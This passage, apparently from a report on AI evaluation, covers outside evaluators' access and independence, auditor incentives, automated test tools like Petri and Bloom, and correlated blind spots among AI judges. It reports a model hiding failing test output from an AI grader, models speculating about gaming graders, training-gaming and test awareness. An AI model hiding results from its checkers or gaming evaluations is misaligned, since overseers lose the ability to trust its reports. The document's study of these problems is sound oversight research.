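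Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems, but a company can benefit from seeing a test without training on it. For instance, it can check which of several versions of a model does best, much as laboratories did with Chatbot Arena. The holdout set offers limited protection against this because it has only 50 problems. If a model can solve 25% of such problems, chance alone would usually put its holdout score anywhere between 13% and 37%. Comparing scores could reveal that a model had memorized the other 250 answers, but a modest advantage would be hard to distinguish from chance.

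Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologized and said the organization should have pushed harder to be open with the mathematicians. He promised to give future contributors clearer information about funding, access and use from the start. Epoch AI's page for the benchmark now discloses that OpenAI funded it and has exclusive access to part of it. Readers can take that into account when reading a score, but OpenAI's competitors still lack the same access.

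### What METR could see and publish

METR, the non-profit that investigated OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, says it takes no funding from frontier developers, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). It still depends on them, because it can examine only what they show it.

In August 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was unlikely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but they credited this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

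Jurkovic and colleagues had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples that the public version left out. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have been too reassured, and without METR would have had no way of knowing it.

The redactions mattered even more in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. The review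 also found it plausible that those models had already crossed a threshold Anthropic meant as an early warning.

The table compares the terms of this work with those of an earlier pilot, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

| METR's work in 2026 | Material | Developers' control over the text | What readers could not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, February to March | Evidence about AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Redaction | Nothing important to the conclusions, apart from exceptions that METR marked |
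| Misalignment review, October | Anthropic's internal risk report and nothing else | Redaction or a veto on publication | Nothing from the review itself |
| Research assessment, November | Extensive internal data from Anthropic | Redaction | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

Anthropic explained that the November redactions removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious reason, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up research could help others do the same. It is also a good commercial reason, and outsiders can't tell how much the commercial motive counted. METR had at least secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

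Anthropic largely set the scope of the October review, because METR was judging an argument that Anthropic had written. The misalignment case in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight claims, including that the company's list of ways things could go wrong is sufficient. METR could dispute that claim, but the terms of the review did not let it run tests for a danger the list omitted. METR had more say in the pilot, which it organized around one danger, AI agents operating within a company but beyond the company's control. The November assessment was METR's own investigation, but it concerned a risk for which Anthropic had already written a threshold.

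In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks it is too early to rely on this kind of auditing. Companies don't make structured claims about loss of control that an auditor could clearly confirm or reject, and researchers have not settled how to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. Cotra wants companies to publish the evidence as well as the verdicts, because a field can't develop standards from judgments it can't inspect. That position conflicts with Anthropic's reason for the November redactions. Some of the dispute could be settled case by case, since evidence about a model's bad behaviour will often reveal less to competitors than evidence about research methods.

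### Access on the developer's terms

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, describes three jobs for outside assessors. They can confirm a company's own evaluations by repeating or reviewing them. They can test the company's safety claims with their own methods. Or they can supplement its staff, for example by designing a test in a field where the company lacks expertise.

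The second job gives outsiders the most freedom, particularly if their search for failures is open-ended. The other two mostly leave the company's list of risks in place. An assessor who repeats a hacking test, for example, will not find out that the company has no test for flattery. The Forum's members also want to decide when to bring assessors in and how deep their assessments should go, depending on the model, the risk and the assessor's qualifications. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives outsiders advice on how to design their evaluations. A developer's experience is useful for this, but the advice comes from a company whose models the evaluators will be judging.

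Limited access can narrow a suite even when no one forbids a test. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. An evaluator with a few days and an ordinary chat window will choose tests that can be run within those limits. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term.

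Developers promised outside evaluators more access in September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", including to the processes that train its models. In October, Abdullahi's *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (2026) reported that METR's researchers were getting this access. Other major companies have committed to opening their operations to evaluators, according to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026).

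Giving outside evaluators more access can improve coverage. Anthropic had missed its January break-in and found it only when staff gathered records for METR's investigation, before METR had read them.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. Gyges replies that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, whereas a bank can't remove its supervisors.

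Gyges is right that METR lacks authority over Anthropic but goes too far in dismissing its influence. In May, a review by METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public text. METR's November findings were also awkward for the company. METR can evidently embarrass Anthropic and sometimes persuade it, but it can't make Anthropic run a test or delay a model. Anthropic could also end the arrangement just when the findings became most inconvenient.

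### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also learn what to look for from a company's employees. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts. OpenAI said that an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

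The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public accounts don't settle who is right. A company may have good reason to discipline people who mishandle secrets, even if the recipient is a trusted evaluator. But an evaluator can't request a record it doesn't know exists. If employees become afraid to mention such records, the company's official contacts will in effect decide what the evaluator examines, even if OpenAI never intended that. Written rules on what staff may tell evaluators would protect both sides better than arguing after a disclosure, if the evaluator helps write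 them and the public can read them.

### Shared friends, funders and worries

Critics of the evaluators often mention effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has focused much of its effort on preventing an AI catastrophe. Curi reports that some people at METR have drawn criticism for close ties to this movement and to the developers whose models they assess. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, is married to a leader of the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR.

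METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR's staff would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic if they were held to accountants' standards of independence. People in the field told Curi that it has always been small and that former developers are well placed to evaluate models. The people who understand a model best will often know those who built it, which is a reason to have rules on when evaluators should withdraw from particular cases.

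The two kinds of tie would also distort a suite differently. An evaluator with friends at a company might be too gentle with its results. A shared fear of catastrophe would, if anything, make an evaluator harsher, and METR's reviews of Anthropic were not gentle. The shared outlook has more effect on what the suite covers, because people who agree on which dangers are most important are likely to overlook similar things.

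Funding can reinforce this. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that a few philanthropic, corporate and government sources supplied the visible funding, which was significantly more concentrated than chance would explain. That doesn't show that one movement controls the field, and many funders and evaluators disclose too little for a full count. Still, if those few funders share a priority, other topics will have fewer capable evaluators, even if everyone is honest. Third parties report on bias and other social impacts in more detail than developers do, but the group that got employee-level access to Anthropic was METR, which concentrates on autonomy and loss of control.

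Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations don't measure how often models create software vulnerabilities or how much their answers vary with the prompt. Booz Allen has a commercial interest in these subjects because it evaluates AI systems for clients, so it can usefully help decide what a suite measures but shouldn't decide alone.

### Whether companies act on the findings

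Choosing a test gains an outsider little if the developer ignores the result. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Harvard, November 2026) looked for public evidence of what happened after outside evaluations. It collected 449 reports by governments, academics and evaluation organizations from March 2023 to August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings.

They classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own policies. Of those, 179 met their criteria for significant risk. They found no specific and proportionate response from the company for 154 of the 179 (86%). Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case led to binding action.

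The 86% figure is an upper limit on how often companies neglected findings. A company counted as responding only if it publicly documented a specific fix and credited the finding for it. One that quietly fixed a flaw would be counted the same as one that did nothing, and companies have reasons to keep some security fixes quiet. But outsiders can't check whether an undisclosed fix works. Requiring companies to state publicly what they changed in response to each serious finding, or why they changed nothing, would reduce both problems with little added burden.

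Internal checks don't make up for the limits on outside evaluators. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave seven of the 12 developers it assessed a zero on involving internal auditors in their safety policies.

### Deciding who should build each test

Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, suggest matching the developer of a test to its subject. They describe four arrangements:

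1. A government develops the evaluation itself, as American agencies did with their classified hacking benchmark.
2. A government works with a contractor. The chemistry test DualChem, which Scale AI built with the US Commerce Department's testing center, is close to this.
3. A third party develops the evaluation with a grant.
4. An AI company develops the evaluation directly, as Anthropic did with its scenarios based on the break-ins.

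They then apply nine criteria in two steps to identify who is capable of developing an evaluation and who is suitable. The distinction is useful because these are often different people. A developer may be the most capable of building a test for hidden flaws in its own model but the least suitable, because it has a conflict of interest. A government may be the only candidate capable of building a bioweapons test that needs classified knowledge. Many university groups could build a test for biased hiring advice, so the choice among them can be based on suitability.

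FrontierMath shows why the source of a grant matters. A third party built it, as in the third arrangement, but with money from a company that wanted to use the scores. Thurnherr and colleagues also note that the boundary between developing an evaluation and conducting it can be unclear. Their classification applies only after somebody has decided to have an evaluation. It can help decide who should build a persuasion test, but not whether persuasion should be tested.

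They also recommend accreditation, in which an official body certifies competent evaluators. Accreditation could keep out firms that sell favourable results, but it could also turn the habits of today's few evaluators into requirements for everyone else, especially while standards are still missing, as Cotra has complained. Rules about conduct are easier to write. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) mentions that evaluators have already proposed minimum conditions for independent work, covering access to models, pay that depends on the outcome, and when to withdraw because of a conflict of interest.

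### A clearinghouse and a lesson from Gujarat

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes taking the choice of evaluator away from developers. Under government oversight, a new federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. The proposal compares this to crash tests and to financial audits of public companies, though the comparison to financial audits is less reassuring than it sounds because public companies pay their own auditors.

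The best evidence for changing who pays comes from pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants had to hire an auditor to measure their emissions, and each plant chose and paid its own. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state's regulator. They took 473 plants and randomly placed 233 of them under new rules, leaving the others under the old system. The new rules had four parts:

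1. Plants received a randomly assigned auditor.
2. The auditor got a fixed fee from a central fund.
3. Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the auditor's measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the heaviest polluters cut the most.

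So auditors with the same training told the truth much more often when they no longer depended on the plant for their next job. But the experiment mostly tested the rules together, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without central payment or repeat measurements.

Central payment should carry over to AI most easily because it works even if only one organization is qualified. Repeat testing may carry over too, since rerunning a test on the same model is often simpler than returning to a chimney to take a second reading. However, the second team needs the same access as the first and has to allow for chance variation in the model's answers.

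Random assignment is harder. The Frontier Model Forum says that few organizations can do rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models. If three can test for a particular danger, but one has just hired the developer's former head of safety and another is busy, only one is left to assign. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants, so an auditor who reported honestly about one could expect plenty of work elsewhere. An evaluator of frontier models will deal with the same few developers repeatedly, and its staff may hope to work for one of them.

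The clearinghouse would also be voluntary for developers, whereas Gujarat's plants had to accept an audit. A company that expected a bad result could stay out. Mandatory audits would prevent this, but they would give whoever runs the clearinghouse considerable power. The Federation itself warns that recent Supreme Court decisions expose American agencies to more partisan influence. A government that could no longer pressure evaluators through funding might still do so through accreditation.

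The biggest difference is that Gujarat's auditors did not decide what to measure. The law listed the pollutants and set the limits, and the new rules led auditors to report honestly on those pollutants. If a clearinghouse had assigned an honest evaluator to check OpenAI's existing tests in April 2025, the evaluator would have confirmed that the results were accurate and still missed the flattery. To find such gaps, a clearinghouse would have to reserve part of each audit for dangers that the evaluator chooses, and pay for that time from the central fund as well.

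## AI systems that find and write tests

Evaluators looking for new dangers have to write scenarios, run them and read the results, which is slow. AI models now do much of this work. The simplest task is writing test questions, which Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic had language models do in 2022. Newer tools hold whole conversations with the model they are testing and score the results, and in one experiment a model also chose what to test.

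### Many tests for one named behaviour

Anthropic released a tool called Bloom in December 2025. As Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, explain, a researcher starts by describing one behaviour and can add example conversations. One of their descriptions is of "delusional sycophancy", in which a model encourages a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs, such as being able to talk to a pet by telepathy. AI models then do the rest in four stages:

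1. A model reads the description and writes a fuller account of the behaviour and how it might appear.
2. A model invents scenarios that might bring the behaviour out.
3. A model acts out each scenario with the target (the model being tested), playing the user and making up the results of any tools the target uses.
4. A judge model scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears, and another model reports on the whole set.

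Gupta and colleagues built tests for delusional sycophancy and three other behaviours in a few days, and ran them on 16 models. Their main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or higher. At that speed, OpenAI could have had a rough test for flattery within a week in April 2025, but only if someone had asked for one.

To check Bloom, the team secretly instructed copies of Claude to behave oddly in ten different ways, such as becoming more and more cheerful during a conversation. Bloom clearly separated nine of the ten from ordinary Claude. The exception was self-promotion. When the researchers read those conversations, they found that ordinary Claude promoted itself about as often as the copy told to do so. They also scored 40 conversations by hand. The scores from Claude Opus 4.1, the best judge, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs, where 1 would mean an identical ranking.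 Opus 4.1 had an advantage because the team had refined the judge's instructions partly by studying that model's mistakes.

These are good results for measuring a behaviour that somebody has already described. The researchers specified which oddity to look for each time, so the experiment doesn't show whether Bloom would have found one by itself.

The choice of AI model affects the test even when the behaviour being tested stays the same. When the team asked for 100 scenarios about political bias, Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model, while GPT-5's were mostly neutral. GPT-5 was also poor at drawing out the growing cheerfulness. Its conversations showed a gap of about one point between the altered Claude and the ordinary one, compared with about six for other models. A developer that used only GPT-5 for these conversations could have concluded that the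 problem barely existed.

Gupta and colleagues warn that Bloom is less suitable for checking whether code works or a proof is correct, because its judge may be unable to verify either. Bloom also can't capture behaviour that depends on real consequences, because it simulates the users and tools.

### Searching from a written scenario

Anthropic had released a broader tool, Petri, two months earlier. A person gives it a "seed", a short description of a situation to explore. An auditor model uses the seed to invent a user, write the target model's standing instructions and start a conversation. If the target resists, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try something else. A judge model then scores each conversation for many behaviours, and people read the most worrying conversations.

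Petri's first release came with 111 seeds, which Anthropic tried on 14 models. Some models, working for fictional organizations, tried to report their employers' wrongdoing to outsiders. Anthropic already knew that Claude could do this, but Petri made it easy to vary the scenario and see when it happened. Models were more likely to report if their instructions gave them a lot of independence or the organization's leaders were involved. Some also tried to report harmless acts, such as putting sugar in candy. These models may have been following the pattern of a familiar story, though someone who read only the original conversations might have thought they had strong moral principles.

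Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) adds 70 seeds, for a total of 181, and describes how researchers develop them. They brainstorm possible behaviours, drawing on real incidents, other research and talks with colleagues. They then write rough seeds, drop the redundant or unclear ones, try the rest on a few models and revise them after reading the results. Anthropic also invites outsiders to contribute. The auditor starts each conversation from a situation that a person thought worth exploring, though it may then take the conversation in an unexpected direction.

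The mix of seeds affects the scores too. Suppose a model scores 0.6 for flattery whenever a scenario invites it and 0 otherwise. Its average is about 0.03 if 10 of the 181 seeds invite flattery, and about 0.13 if 40 do. Anthropic acknowledges that the frequency of such scenarios is "largely arbitrary" and advises people to use the scores mainly to compare models.

In the same update, researchers tried to make the tests harder to recognize. An AI model checked the auditor's messages and asked for a rewrite if they seemed implausible, and the researchers rewrote the existing seeds by hand. Together, these changes cut signs of test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47%. But the researchers had also hidden the opportunities for bad behaviour more carefully, and some models missed them. A lower score for taking drastic action without being asked could therefore mean that a model behaved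 better or that it never noticed the opportunity.

Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Anthropic gave control of Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds evaluation tools, in May 2026. Anthropic wanted other companies to find the results credible. Petri's third version includes Bloom and an add-on called Dish, which runs tests with the instructions and software that accompany a model in real use. Britain's AI Security Institute has made Petri a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research.

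Meridian Labs' current documentation, *Inspect Petri*, lists more than 170 built-in seeds and 38 behaviours to score, and users can replace any of them. The tool's handover from Anthropic to Meridian Labs removes an obvious conflict of interest in its maintenance. But an evaluator who uses the default settings is probably still testing for many of the problems that Anthropic's researchers were originally worried about.

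Anthropic's own audits use far more scenarios. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of Anthropic's method, reports 2,300 sessions per model, based on about 1,150 scenarios that people wrote.

### A model that proposes its own tasks

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, removed the human-written scenarios almost entirely. They made one model the "scientist" and another the "subject", though the same model could play both parts. The process is a loop:

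1. The researchers start an archive with a few trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting.
2. The scientist sees a random sample of the archive and proposes a new kind of task, writing the instructions and the scoring method as computer code. It checks its work and adjusts the difficulty.
3. The scientist compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it unless it is "interestingly new".
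4. The subject attempts the task several times. Consistent success counts as a capability and consistent failure as a weakness. The task joins the archive, and the loop starts again.

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks at about ten cents each. The tasks fell into 25 groups, including puzzles, programming, creative writing and legal interpretation. About 20% of proposals were still new at the end of the search.

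Some of the failures were surprisingly basic. In one task, GPT-4o had to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalize each one and replace "dog" with "cat". It did the first two but didn't replace "dog".

Human reviewers considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic scores also agreed well with human judgments of whether an answer was correct, with an F1 score of 0.86 out of 1. F1 combines the share of AI-accepted answers that people judged correct with the share of correct answers that the AI accepted. The AI was slightly too generous, and it agreed less with people on very difficult tasks, where an evaluator would most want help.

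One result that Lu and colleagues present as an example of good spatial reasoning shows how errors can get through. The scientist wrote a task that gave three views of a solid object and asked what it was. The task was faulty because the front view was a square four units high with a triangle three units high on top, for a total of seven, while the side view was only five units tall. The subject, GPT-4o, contradicted itself by answering that the object was a pyramid three units high and then giving its total height as five.

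The search covered different tasks when a different model acted as the scientist. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposing tasks for GPT-4o, the same number of rounds produced 2,873 tasks in 46 groups. Many of these tasks were more unusual, such as designing a language for an underwater species that navigates by echo. Lu and colleagues recommend using several scientists for this reason. They also recommend using the method to add to existing safety tests, not to replace them.

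The model in this experiment had more freedom to choose tests than Bloom or Petri allows, but it chose them for novelty. A test involving a language for underwater creatures is new, but almost no decision about releasing a model would depend on it. A second test of biased hiring advice might matter much more, but the filter could still reject it because the archive already had one.

### Teaching an AI judge to apply experts' standards

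All these tools need a judge, and an AI judge may apply different standards from those of subject experts. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) try to solve this by building the judge from experts' reasoning. They tested the method on how AI models report the news. All of them are affiliated with Forum AI, which developed the method, so they have a stake in how well it performs.

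They first interviewed senior practitioners about real AI answers, asking what they noticed and what would have changed their minds. A small group turned the interviews into written standards with rating scales. Other experts used the standards to label a set of answers, and a senior expert settled disagreements. Engineers then adjusted an AI judge until its labels matched the experts' as closely as possible, without changing the standards to suit the judge.

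The AI judge had to identify the type of each source that a model cited, such as scholarly or commercial, and whether a state controlled it. On examples set aside for testing, its F1 scores were 0.81 for source type and 0.97 for state control. It scored 0.86 on whether an answer was politically neutral. The experts agreed with each other fairly well on neutrality, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Their alpha was only 0.65 on whether a biased answer leaned left or right, just below the team's minimum of 0.67. Alpha and F1 measure different things, so comparing these figures doesn't show whether the judge agrees with experts as well as experts agree with each other.

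The team also asked two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to devise their own ways of rating sources without the experts' standards or labels.

| Comparison with the experts' ratings | Claude Code with expert standards | Claude Code alone | Codex alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking individual sources (correlation) | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Spotting bad sources (Cohen's kappa) | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
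| Ranking whole answers by their sources (correlation) | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Average error on a 100-point scale | 12.8 | 28.9 | 27.6 |

The experiment doesn't quite show that experts' reasoning is the critical ingredient, as Goldfarb and colleagues conclude, because the expert panel had defined what counted as a bad source and the two agents working alone had to guess the definition. Giving the agents only the definition, or a few dozen labelled examples, might have closed much of the gap. The team plans experiments to separate these effects. Even the expert-based judge was only moderately good at ranking whole answers.

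The standards also contain value judgments, which the AI judge applies at scale. Under these rules, the BBC is not state-controlled because its editors are independent, and a model is not neutral if it refuses to argue for one side when asked. Both rules are defensible, but the team accepts that another panel might have written different ones. When experts disagreed deeply, a larger group voted, and the AI judge received only the winning answer. Goldfarb and colleagues want future versions to record such disagreements, which would help show when an average hides a divided panel.

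### Claude's part in evaluating Claude

Some developers use a model to help evaluate itself. In its February 2026 safety report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that it had used the model extensively to debug the software for the model's own evaluations, analyse results and fix problems "under time pressure". A model with bad intentions could have used that access to influence the tests. Anthropic thought the risk was small because it considered its training unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals and had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The second reason is weaker if the model helped repair some of the tests that looked for those goals.

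Anthropic warned that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand, so even an honest mistake by the model writing a scoring program could make a dangerous model look safe.

Claude's role is more visible in later documents. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report contains Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, includes a similar review of the alignment assessment, as did an earlier system card. The September card also has a section on possible blind spots in the automated audit, which rated Mythos 5.1 slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour.

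That card reports a test in which a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards ran influence campaigns on simulated people. The model scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because nobody knows whether real people would have responded the same way.

AI models also help check whether Claude's test results are reliable. According to cheema, Anthropic used two models to measure how often awareness of a test influenced Mythos 5.2. One investigated each audit transcript, and the other scored it.

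Claude might be lenient when judging other Claude models. Anthropic tests for this by checking whether a judge gives a transcript a better score when told that Claude wrote it. *Section 4b*, an outside summary of the system card for Mythos Preview, reports a difference of less than 0.2 points on a 10-point scale for both Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, though the older Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism. This suggests that the two newer models have little bias towards transcripts labelled as Claude's, but the test can't rule out that two Claude models overlook the same problem because they learned from similar data.

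### Little evidence on choosing priorities

Researchers studying these tools have mostly examined whether an AI can produce a valid test, bring out a behaviour that someone has described, or score it as a person would. None of these studies examined whether an AI would divide a limited testing budget well among bioweapons, flattery and biased hiring advice. The closest evidence comes from swapping one model for another. Claude and GPT-4o explored different subjects, and Grok 4 and GPT-5 wrote different political questions. These results show that the choice of model affects coverage, but not which model chose better.

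A direct test could use known failures. Researchers could give a model only the information that OpenAI had in early April 2025, ask it to rank possible tests, and see how high it ranked a test for flattery. They could give human experts the same task. But any recent model has probably read about the flattering version of GPT-4o, so a high ranking might reflect memory instead of foresight. A fair trial would need failures that became public after the model's training data ended. It would also need to count false alarms, because a model could avoid missing any risk by rating them all highly.

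## Whether AI systems can be trusted to set the priorities

None of the developers, panels or governments described so far has let an AI system choose what to test. Anthropic has come closest, by asking a model to look for gaps in an assessment while people decided what to do about them. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.8, it gave another of its models, Mythos Preview, a near-final draft of the alignment assessment and access to many internal discussion channels, and asked whether the draft left out anything important. Mythos Preview called the draft broadly accurate but pointed out that no evaluation specifically tested for training-gaming, in which a model works out how its training will score it and behaves accordingly. Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have better measurements of this.

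### The case for handing over the choice

Models change faster than most of the bodies that decide what to test. China took 20 months to turn its list of risks into a national standard, and the EU does not have to review its code until 2027. Even a developer can fall behind. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that by February 2026 Anthropic's models had reached the top of the scale on most of the company's autonomy tests. Anthropic's judgment about the risk from automated R&D then rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. An AI system that monitored scores daily could have requested harder tests before the old ones stopped being useful.

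AI can also read far more than a committee can. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic used an older Claude model to summarize several hundred thousand training transcripts and flag the strange ones. In roughly 0.1% of training episodes, Opus 4.8 had speculated about how to satisfy its grader in ways that departed from the task's purpose. A person who read 50 transcripts a day would find one of these about every 20 working days, and might not realize they formed a pattern.

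The human record on setting priorities is poor. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, Anthropic overlooked a break-in in its own records, and companies helped shape some of the rules that apply to them. An AI system that wasn't an excellent judge of priorities could still improve on this record if it made different mistakes from the people it worked with.

### A model that sets its own exam

If Claude chose the tests for Claude, it could overlook problems even without trying to hide them. Training that gives a model a bad habit may also lead it to treat the habit as normal, and it would then have no reason to propose a test for it.

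There is some evidence of models trying to control what a checker sees. In one case, an AI grader read the last 400 kilobytes of Opus 4.8's work and told it to continue as long as tests were failing. Opus 4.8 decided the grader was wrong, so it stopped writing the word "failed" and produced a large volume of clean output to push the earlier failures out of the grader's view. Anthropic describes such cases as very rare, and the model was trying to finish its task. But a model that chose its own tests could hide a failure much more easily.

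Evaluation by a related model is not much better. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that the model's evaluators came largely from its own family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Anthropic acknowledges this problem for one of its tests, which Opus 4.7 graded, but doubts that it explains much of Opus 4.8's good score.

AI judges seem to favour themselves less than people once thought. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduced four influential studies of this favouritism. On average, judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured effect, and half of the results lost statistical significance once the researchers allowed for it. In *Structured but Fragile* (2026), four chatbots rated plans for defending computer networks after researchers swapped the names of the models that wrote them. Across 108 comparisons, putting a judge's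 name on another model's plan changed the judge's score by an average of zero.

These results make it unlikely that AI judges favour a model just because it carries their own name, but they can still favour models that resemble them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine AI judges mark the answers of 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that tended to make the same mistakes as they did, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arose because similar models were often more accurate too, but after the researchers controlled for accuracy, it was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although on the multiple-choice version the Llama model had scored 51% and the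 Qwen model 41%. Using a judge from another company therefore helps only to the extent that the judge differs from the model it is judging.

The people who would otherwise set the priorities also have interests, as OpenAI did when it judged persuasion against its own criteria. Delegating the choice to an AI system wouldn't remove those interests. Anthropic wrote the question for Mythos Preview, selected the material and asked for a summary that revealed nothing competitively sensitive. These were reasonable limits for a published review, but a company with worse motives could steer an AI system in the same way and then call the result independent.

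### Blind spots that models share

Suppose there are 100 types of failure, and a human panel and an AI system each miss 20 of them. If their misses are independent, the AI misses about a fifth of the panel's 20, so both miss about 4 of the same types. If they tend to miss the same types, the overlap could be larger, for example 15.

| Invented example with 100 failure types | Independent misses | 15 misses coincide |
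|---|---|---|
| Missed by the panel alone | 20 | 20 |
| Missed by the AI alone | 20 | 20 |
| Missed by both | 4 | 15 |
| Found by the AI after the panel missed them | 16 | 5 |

The AI performs equally well in both columns when tested alone. Adding it to the panel helps in both cases, but three times as much when the misses are independent. Replacing the panel with the AI doesn't help in either case.

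Research suggests that language models make many of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they often chose the same wrong answer. Among 349 models on one leaderboard, this happened 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% if they had chosen at random. Among 71 models on a second leaderboard, the figures were 60% and 33%. The errors of more accurate models overlapped more, even when the models came from different companies. Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models, so improving the models may not solve the problem.

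Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms picked a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants in that model's ranking. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants independently. Similarly, if one model ranks a risk too low, the next model could rank it just as low.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel of AI judges gains from having more members. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, on 1,000 items that 100 people had each labelled. With *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, the number of independent votes is:

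effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

The average correlation between judges was 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if they were independent. Even an unlimited number of equally correlated judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes hardly helped. Human panels were equivalent to between 4 and 5.8 independent judges, so people also share blind spots, but fewer than these judges do.

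Britain's AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs used judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google when they ran Petri on Opus 4.8. If those three were as correlated as Kohli's nine judges, they would count as about 1.7 independent judges.

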